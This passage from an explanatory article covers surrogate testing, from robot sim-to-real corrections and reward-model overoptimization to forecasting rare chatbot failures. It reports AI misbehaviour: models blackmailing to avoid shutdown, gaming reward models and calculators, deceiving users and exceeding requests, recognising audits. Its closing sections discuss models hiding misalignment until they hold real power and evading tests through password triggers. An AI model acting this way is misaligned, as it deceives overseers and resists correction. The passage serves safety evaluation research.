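| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last test, π0 nearly always succeeded, with an average real score of 0.98 out of 1. The few failures were not the ones the simulator predicted, so subtracting the simulated scores only added noise.

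Judging by the variances, enough simulation should have nearly halved the number of real trials needed for the tomato policy. SureSim saved less, probably because its small-sample intervals have to allow for a wider range of possible values. A real score lies between 0 and 1, but the difference between a real and a simulated score can range from −1 to 1.

Chance also weakens the agreement between paired simulated and real trials. A policy that succeeds half the time from a given position may succeed in the simulator and fail in reality even if the simulator is perfect. The researchers therefore averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions for each real starting position. The extra simulations take little compute, and the method is worth copying.

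The library objects are a weaker part of the study, because SureSim assumes they resemble the real ones. In the π0 test with four positions, the simulated score averaged 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the library objects. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825. The library objects may have been somewhat harder. If so, the interval describes a different mix of objects from the one in the laboratory. Before using a correction, a team should check that the surrogate gives similar averages on the paired and extra trials.

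### Reweighting a bank of simulators

A team may have many simulators and not know which to trust. In 2026, Chen, Mahboob and Weng, in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, proposed using all of them and changing their weights as real results arrive. Each simulator in the bank predicts the average and the variance of the real scores. For each real trial, the method works as follows:

1. Combine the simulators' predictions, using their current weights, into one predicted average m and one variance v.
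2. Compare m with the current estimate of real performance, θ. If m is higher, bet that the next real score will be above θ, and if m is lower, bet that it will be below.
3. Set the size of the bet to |m − θ|/v, up to a maximum of 1. A more cautious version halves it.
4. Run the real trial. The new estimate is the average of all real scores so far, weighted by the size of their bets.
5. Give more weight to the simulators that predicted the score well.

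Suppose two simulators have equal weight and predict averages of 0.5 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. With a learning rate of 1, a real score of 0.7 changes their weights to 41% and 59% and raises the combined prediction from 0.65 to 0.68.

The method also keeps a running total called wealth, which starts at 1, grows when bets are right and shrinks when they are wrong. If the bets have no predictive value, the probability that wealth reaches 20 by the end of the test is at most 5%. High wealth is therefore evidence that the simulators are informative, but Chen and colleagues caution that wealth is not the probability that the estimate beats a simple average.

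One test of the method used a small robot arm that moved a bucket to a target. The simulators were various artificial probability distributions, not models of the arm. With most banks of these distributions, the method still estimated the average placement error more accurately than a simple average of the same real trials, especially in the later rounds. A bank of 17 distributions skewed towards low values did not help.

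This is probably because the bets shrink as the estimate approaches the bank's prediction, so later results barely change the estimate. It tends to settle near the prediction, which helps if the prediction is about right but hurts if the whole bank is wrong in the same direction.

The robot evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the 90 series of 30 trials were overlapping stretches of the same 119 trials, which also supplied the "true" answer. The version that did best overall set its bets using the true average, which a real team wouldn't know. Prediction-powered inference requires a simulator that can reproduce individual trials, so this method is promising for simulators that can't. But it gives no confidence interval, so a team that must show that a success rate is above a limit should prefer paired trials.

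### Why the best-looking system disappoints

Both kinds of correction estimate the performance of a single system chosen in advance. But teams often use a surrogate to choose the best of many systems, and picking the one with the highest score biases that score upward.

Suppose a team tests 20 policies whose real success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. The simulator is right on average, but its errors also have a standard deviation of 5 points across policies, because its physics suits some policies better than others. Running more simulated trials doesn't reduce these errors.

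The simulated scores then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points. The highest of 20 values from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about 13 points better than average. It is really only about 6.6 points better. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the general formula is:

expected real lead = surrogate lead × var(quality) / [var(quality) + var(error)]

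Here the two variances are equal, so half the winner's apparent lead is real. Choosing the winner still makes sense because a policy picked at random would have no lead on average. But the forecast of the winner's performance is 6.6 points too high, and this error grows with the number of candidates. The best of 1,000 such policies would appear to be about 23 points above average but would actually be about 11.5 above.

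A correction averaged over all 20 policies wouldn't help, because the simulator's average error is zero. The team has to run paired trials on the winner. If it used real trials to choose among the finalists, it needs new ones to estimate the winner's performance, because the trials used to make the choice will tend to overestimate it.

### Simulation optimization bias

Training a policy in a simulator is also a form of selection, because the algorithm searches through a huge number of possible policies for one with a high score. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, gave this effect a precise definition. They trained policies on many versions of a simulator, with masses, friction and delays drawn at random from a chosen distribution. Let J(θ, ξ) be the score of policy θ in the simulator with physical settings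 ξ, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be its average score over n sampled simulators. Then:

simulation optimization bias = E[max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ)] − max over θ of E[J(θ, ξ)]

The first term is the best score that training can reach on the n sampled simulators, averaged over possible samples. The second is the best score that any policy can reach over the whole distribution. The bias can't be negative, because the policy that is best overall scores the same on a random sample, on average, as on the whole distribution, and the policy that is best on a sample scores at least as well on that sample. The bias shrinks as n grows.

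The bias can't be calculated directly, so Muratore and colleagues estimated a related quantity, which is how far a trained policy falls short of the best possible one:

1. Train a candidate policy on a set of randomly sampled simulators.
2. Sample several fresh sets of simulators. Starting from the candidate, train a reference policy on each set.
3. Run the candidate in each reference policy's simulators and measure how much worse it does.
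4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average shortfall. If it is above a chosen threshold, start again with more simulators.

The reference policies have an advantage because they were trained on the simulators used for the comparison, so the estimate tends to be too high. That is the safer error, but the estimate can still be too low if the training algorithm fails to find good reference policies.

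The researchers tested their policies on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Policies trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation but succeeded in only two of the real trials. Policies trained on randomized simulators mostly succeeded, including those trained by a different method without the stopping rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence for randomizing the simulator, but weaker evidence that the estimated shortfall predicts real performance.

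Fresh simulators can reveal only errors that vary within the distribution. All the policies did worse on the real cart than in simulation, and Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause was a worn plastic gear that none of the simulators included. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), researchers suggested as early as 2010 that the best solutions in simulation often rely on effects the simulator models badly. If every simulator models an effect badly in the same way, a team can discover the error only on the real machine.

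### Reward-model overoptimization

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they train a model to get high scores from a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this training can go before it does harm. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices, optimized a chatbot's replies against a proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

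The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. In the simplest method, best-of-n, the chatbot writes n replies and the proxy picks one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of replies has moved from the original model's. The gold score follows:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero, its starting value, at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d × (α − β × log d). Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons allowed more improvement.

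The bell-curve model of selection can't explain the fall in real quality, because in that model real quality always rises with the surrogate score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues think the surrogate becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better in its training examples, it may reward answers that are far too long.

Later studies found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The chatbots still got worse after too much training, and the formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well.

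In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the team allows, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

They derived this from a simple model, similar to the 20-policy example, in which each reply's quality is a random draw from a bell curve and the team chooses using noisy comparisons. They then tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

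The formula implies that the achievable gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about a quarter. The formula also implies that a team should increase K only in proportion to log M, since further optimization can't increase the gain and may do harm.

In all three studies, an AI model supplied the "real" scores, so the studies show how a chatbot can exploit the difference between two models but don't measure the difference between a reward model and what users want. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for a model capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately.

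### When to repeat the correction

A correction applies to one system on one set of tasks. In the SureSim study, removing one of the four starting positions changed the correlation for π0 from 0.59 to −0.05 and the average correction from about half a point to 5 points. A team that had measured the correction on all four positions and then used it for the three easier ones would have been wrong by 4 to 5 points, even with the same robot, policy and simulator.

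New systems need new pairs for the same reason. SIMPLER's original correlation of 0.92 did not hold for newer policies on another robot. A team that has corrected many similar systems can estimate the risk of skipping new pairs. If past corrections averaged 12 points with a standard deviation of 4, the team can subtract 12 from the next system's score, but should include the 4-point standard deviation in the uncertainty. This assumes the next system resembles the earlier ones.

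A few new pairs are unlikely to show whether an old correction still holds. If 20 new pairs vary as much as those in the worked example with 6 disagreements, the new correction has a standard error of 7.3 points. Even if the true correction had fallen from 12 points to zero, the measured change might not be statistically significant.

The correction also stops being valid when anyone trains on the surrogate or searches for systems that score well on it, as AI agents did when they found shortcuts in the weak-to-strong tests. Pairs collected before training measure the surrogate's error on the old system, but training favours whatever the surrogate overrates. The team should therefore reserve some real trials for the final system before the training or search starts.

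During a long training run, developers can also update the surrogate by collecting new human ratings and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit for reinforcement learning, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. Dividing a total distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. Retraining reduces the harm from replies that the reward model has never seen, but it does not remove the ordinary selection effect. After several rounds, developers still need real ratings of the finished chatbot to know how good it is.

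## What can be claimed when the real outcome cannot be observed

A developer can correct a surrogate only by comparing it with real results. Sometimes there are none because the failure is too rare to turn up in a test, the company never released the model, or the conditions of use do not exist yet.

### Rare failures

Suppose a team replays 100,000 conversations with a new chatbot and finds no case in which it reveals another user's private data. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, known as the rule of three. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 100,000, or 0.003%. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new type of misalignment would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at about this rate or higher, and their later audit of real conversations found none.

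The rule assumes that the grader catches every case. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6 in 100,000. The limit is also on the rate in the surrogate, not the rate in deployment. GPT-5.4's real rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the simulated rate, and an error that large would raise a limit of 3 in 100,000 to 63 in 100,000.

Even a very low rate can mean many failures in a popular product. If a team finds no cases in a million conversations, the upper limit on the rate is 3 per million, which still allows 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears in a simulation of 1 million is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 10%. A team would need to simulate about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it.

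Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the uneven sample. Suppose a failure happens only when the model can delete files, which it can in 1% of conversations. If the failure rate in those conversations is 1 in 100,000, a million of them would contain about 10 failures. The team would multiply the measured rate by 1% to get the overall rate. This works only if the team knows where failures are likely. A failure that needs a tool no earlier model had won't appear in any sample of old conversations.

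### Extrapolating from near misses

A chatbot's replies vary, so a question that it answers safely today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. They call the chance that a given query produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

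1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, for example by generating many replies to it.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest scores. Fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score there is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

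The line is approximately straight because, for many distributions, the highest values in large samples follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution. This result comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies such values.

In a simplified example with two points instead of ten, the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 (10⁻²), and the tenth worst has one of 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). Moving from the tenth worst query (the top 1%) to the worst (the top 0.1%) shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 3 to 2. If the line holds, each further tenfold increase in queries again shrinks it by a third, to 1.33 at 10,000 queries and 0.89 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore produce the bad behaviour about 13% of the time, although no test query did so more than 1% of the time.

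Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for much larger sets. For most tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes far less compute than generating replies. The table shows the average forecast errors, converted into factors, for this method and for a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

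| What they forecast | Average error, ten highest scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50× | 250× |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold, from 1,000 queries | 6× | 11,000× |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 queries | 20× | 320× |

The forecasts for the worst query had an average error of 50×, but 72% of them were within a factor of ten. A minority must have missed by factors in the thousands. In most of those cases, the forecast and the actual probability were probably both tiny, because the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. When the researchers forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This is an advantage because an underestimate could lead a developer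 to release an unsafe model.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote full replies. The average error was only about 1.5×, and the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another test, they gave a model various standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The average error was 5 percentage points overall but 14 points on questions where the small sample had not yet produced a bad choice, which are the ones a developer needs a forecast for.

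In all these tests, "deployment" meant a larger set of queries from the same source. The method assumes that test queries and real ones have the same distribution, so the results show that it can extrapolate to more queries, but not whether it can extrapolate to different kinds of queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers change their approach when it fails.

The method also needs some queries that come close to eliciting the misbehavior. If a model misbehaves only when it reads a secret password, every query without the password may have an elicitation probability of practically zero. The line would then predict safety no matter how many users later typed the password.

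### Models that never reach users

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as a delay. Either way, that version has no public traffic from which to measure how often it would have deceived people.

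OpenAI can therefore claim that the model failed its tests, but not that the tests measured the deployment gap correctly. The decision to hold the model back may still have been right, because a company doesn't need an exact forecast to do that when a mistaken release could do much more harm than a delay.

The missing data matter more when the company later judges how good its tests are. Suppose four models would each misbehave in 20 of 100,000 replies. The test's forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low, and they are 10 for two of the models and 40 for the other two. The company releases only models with forecasts below 25, so it sees real rates only for the two with forecasts of 10, and both rates are twice as high as predicted.

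If the company concludes that its test always underestimates by half, it will double every future forecast. Doubling would be correct for similar models with forecasts of 10, but it would turn a forecast of 40 into 80, when the real rate of the withheld models was 20. The company's record contains the problems its test missed but none of the false alarms, so the company can't use it to work out how many safe models the test would stop.

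A company can fill some of this gap by giving older models, which people have already used, the same test that stopped this one, and checking whether high scores went with more misbehaviour. It may also have data from its own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring. If employees use a model that the public never gets, the company can compare a forecast for employees' tasks with what happened. But employees are not typical users, and some models may be too risky even for them.

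Companies may also start to make these decisions earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which appeared on the day the company confirmed the Astra decision, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The long-term aim is a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about the risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that matching the rigour of those industries is difficult because each new level of AI capability adds its own complexity. If a company stops a training run on this basis, there will be no finished model to test.

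### The case that surrogates still support progress

Some conditions in which AI might be used have never existed. Nobody has supervised an AI whose work no human can judge, or given an AI lasting control of a large company. The weak-to-strong setup imitates flawed supervision, but its tasks have known answers. Researchers disagree about how much tests under present conditions reveal about these future ones, and two researchers at Anthropic have argued opposing sides.

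Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, is the more optimistic. His main evidence comes from automated audits similar to Petri. In these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Simple fixes worked well. For example, earlier models were often willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, but after Anthropic added some training data aimed at such behaviour, the blackmail rate fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

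One objection is that the models might only have learned to recognize the audits. Leike replies that Anthropic used the models' internal activity to estimate this effect and found it small compared with the overall improvement. The company also removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and the final model was less aware and less misaligned. This is useful evidence against the objection, but Leike acknowledges that it concerns only Anthropic's models.

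Leike thinks developers need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, by themselves. Humans could still check that model's work, because it would be in their own field. His argument depends on present models reaching this level through many small steps, as he expects, so that developers can update their safeguards along the way. On this view, a surrogate only has to predict the next step, and developers can observe the result before they take another.

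He also admits that current work is "on easy mode" because people can still understand what models produce. Once they can't, he writes, improving a model would feel like raising its score on a test that developers can't see and don't fully trust. Anthropic has also made little progress on tasks where good work is hard to define, such as alignment research.

### The case that the decisive shift is never sampled

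Hubinger (2025) agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are pretty well aligned, but argues that this is weak evidence about the future because the conditions that would make alignment hard have not yet arisen.

When a person can read a transcript and see what went wrong, developers can fix the problem and test again. Hubinger thinks this is still possible with present models, since their transcripts may be long but not beyond human understanding. A more capable model might make mistakes too subtle for anyone to find, which would leave developers without ground truth.

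Hubinger expects later models to be better at hiding misalignment than the misaligned models researchers have found so far. Those were easy to catch because they wrote their reasons in their chain of thought and researchers could bring out the behaviour with invented scenarios.

Hubinger's greatest concern is training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for years. Such training rewards gaining money and influence, and he thinks enough of it would produce a model with lasting goals of its own. That model would have a reason to behave well during training, so that developers don't change its goals before it is deployed. Training would then stop correcting it, because it would already get good scores. In early 2024, he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this at 20 to 25%. He says developers have barely begun this kind of training, so the absence of the problem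 in current results is no reassurance.

A short calculation shows where the two cases diverge. Suppose a tester thinks a model is either well behaved or waiting for real power before it misbehaves. After some tests, the odds that it is waiting are:

new odds = old odds × P(results | waiting) / P(results | well behaved)

If a model that is waiting to misbehave reveals itself in 1% of tests, its chance of passing 300 independent tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Assuming a safe model always passes, a clean record would then cut the odds that the model is waiting by a factor of about 20. But if a waiting model never reveals itself, it always passes too, and the odds stay the same however many tests are run. The value of testing therefore depends on whether a dangerous model would make detectable mistakes while developers could still act on them.

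Gradual progress gives some reason to hope so, because models that are bad at concealment should appear before models that are good at it. But developers train away the failures they find, so a falling rate of visible misbehaviour could mean either that models have become safer or that only well-hidden misbehaviour remains. White-box tools might distinguish these cases. Hubinger sees no fundamental reason why such tools should get harder to use as models become more capable, but the results on model organisms show that current tools are unreliable.

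Hubinger also supports using AI to do alignment research, but doubts that this removes the problem. Developers first have to align the AI that does the research, which may require solving some of the hard parts of alignment. They might also have little time to use it if they are racing competitors.

Leike suggests asking models to replicate important findings many times, but a reader of his post commented that copies of one model tend to make the same errors. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of missing a flaw, three attempts would all miss it once in 1,000 cases, but if every copy misses the same flaws, the chance stays at 10%. Replication by the same model is therefore a weak check on the errors that people can't catch themselves.

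Even a real improvement in alignment might be too slow. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but argues that the improvement doesn't match the higher stakes. If the rate of serious misbehaviour halves while companies give AI ten times as many dangerous tasks, the number of serious incidents rises fivefold.

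Leike's record of small steps is good evidence about the next model, as long as people can still check its work. It is much weaker evidence about the first model whose work they can't check, because no earlier step involved that change. Hubinger still expects the strongest evidence for a future training method to come from trying it on model organisms first, including ones trained on long tasks. He also thinks Anthropic and other companies should test models on records of real internal work, although he thinks models will eventually recognize these too, since past data always differ from future data.

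### Treating each environment as reality in turn

A team can't measure its error in a future environment, but it can measure how well it predicts one existing environment from others. It does this as follows:

1. Choose several environments in which the real outcome is known, and measure the same systems in all of them.
2. Decide how to measure the dissimilarity between environments before looking at the results.
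3. Treat one environment as if it were deployment. Hide its results and forecast each system's gap there from the remaining environments.
4. Reveal the results and record the error. Repeat with each environment in turn.
5. Plot the errors against dissimilarity. Report the largest error as well as the average, and compare both with the simple forecast that nothing changes.

Unlike leave-one-domain-out validation, which helps a team choose a model's settings, this procedure measures how wrong the team's forecasts are.

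In the invented example below, a company measures the share of tasks that its AI agent handles safely. It compares two environments on six features (date, language, type of user, type of task, tools, and amount of money at stake) and counts how many differ. The table gives the average drop across several models, in percentage points, and the number of features that differ from the most similar other environment.

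| Environment treated as reality | Features that differ | Forecast drop | Actual drop | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older chats | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Newer chats | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Spanish chats from schools | 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Employees' coding tasks | 3 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Small purchases for shops | 4 | 9 | 16 | 7 |

The error grows by about 2 points with each additional difference. If the company wants to let the agent make larger purchases for Spanish-speaking shops, it should expect its forecast to be wrong by about 3 points, because these purchases differ in two features from the small ones it has tested. All the large errors in the table are underestimates, so the real drop is probably larger than forecast.

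No study covered here has carried out this whole procedure, but some have done parts of it. Jones and colleagues treated a larger set of queries as deployment, so the two sets differed only in size. Williams and colleagues made larger errors with the older WildChat conversations than with recent private ones, which gives two points on such a curve. If Petri's scores are treated as the real outcome, the close match between model rankings on WildChat and Petri could give another point.

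Five environments are very few. If the future environment were a random draw from the same population as k tested ones, the chance that its error would exceed all of theirs would be 1/(k + 1). With five environments that is 1 in 6, and a team would need 19 to reduce it to 5%. The calculation assumes that the future environment resembles the tested ones as much as they resemble one another, which is doubtful for anything unprecedented.

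A dissimilarity measure can also miss the difference that matters most. Suppose the company gives its agent control of a shop's entire budget. The company counts only one difference from the small purchases, the amount of money, so it expects an error of 1 point. But a model that has been waiting for real power could behave very differently because of that one difference. The company can raise the spending limit in stages, from $10 to $100 to $1,000, and forecast each stage from the earlier ones. It would then learn whether behaviour changes gradually with the amount, but not whether it changes suddenly at some higher amount.

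The procedure also cannot detect a model that behaves well only where it can be checked. Such a model would have no gap in any tested environment, so the forecast error would stay at zero however dissimilar the environments were. The company would get the same results from a safe model.
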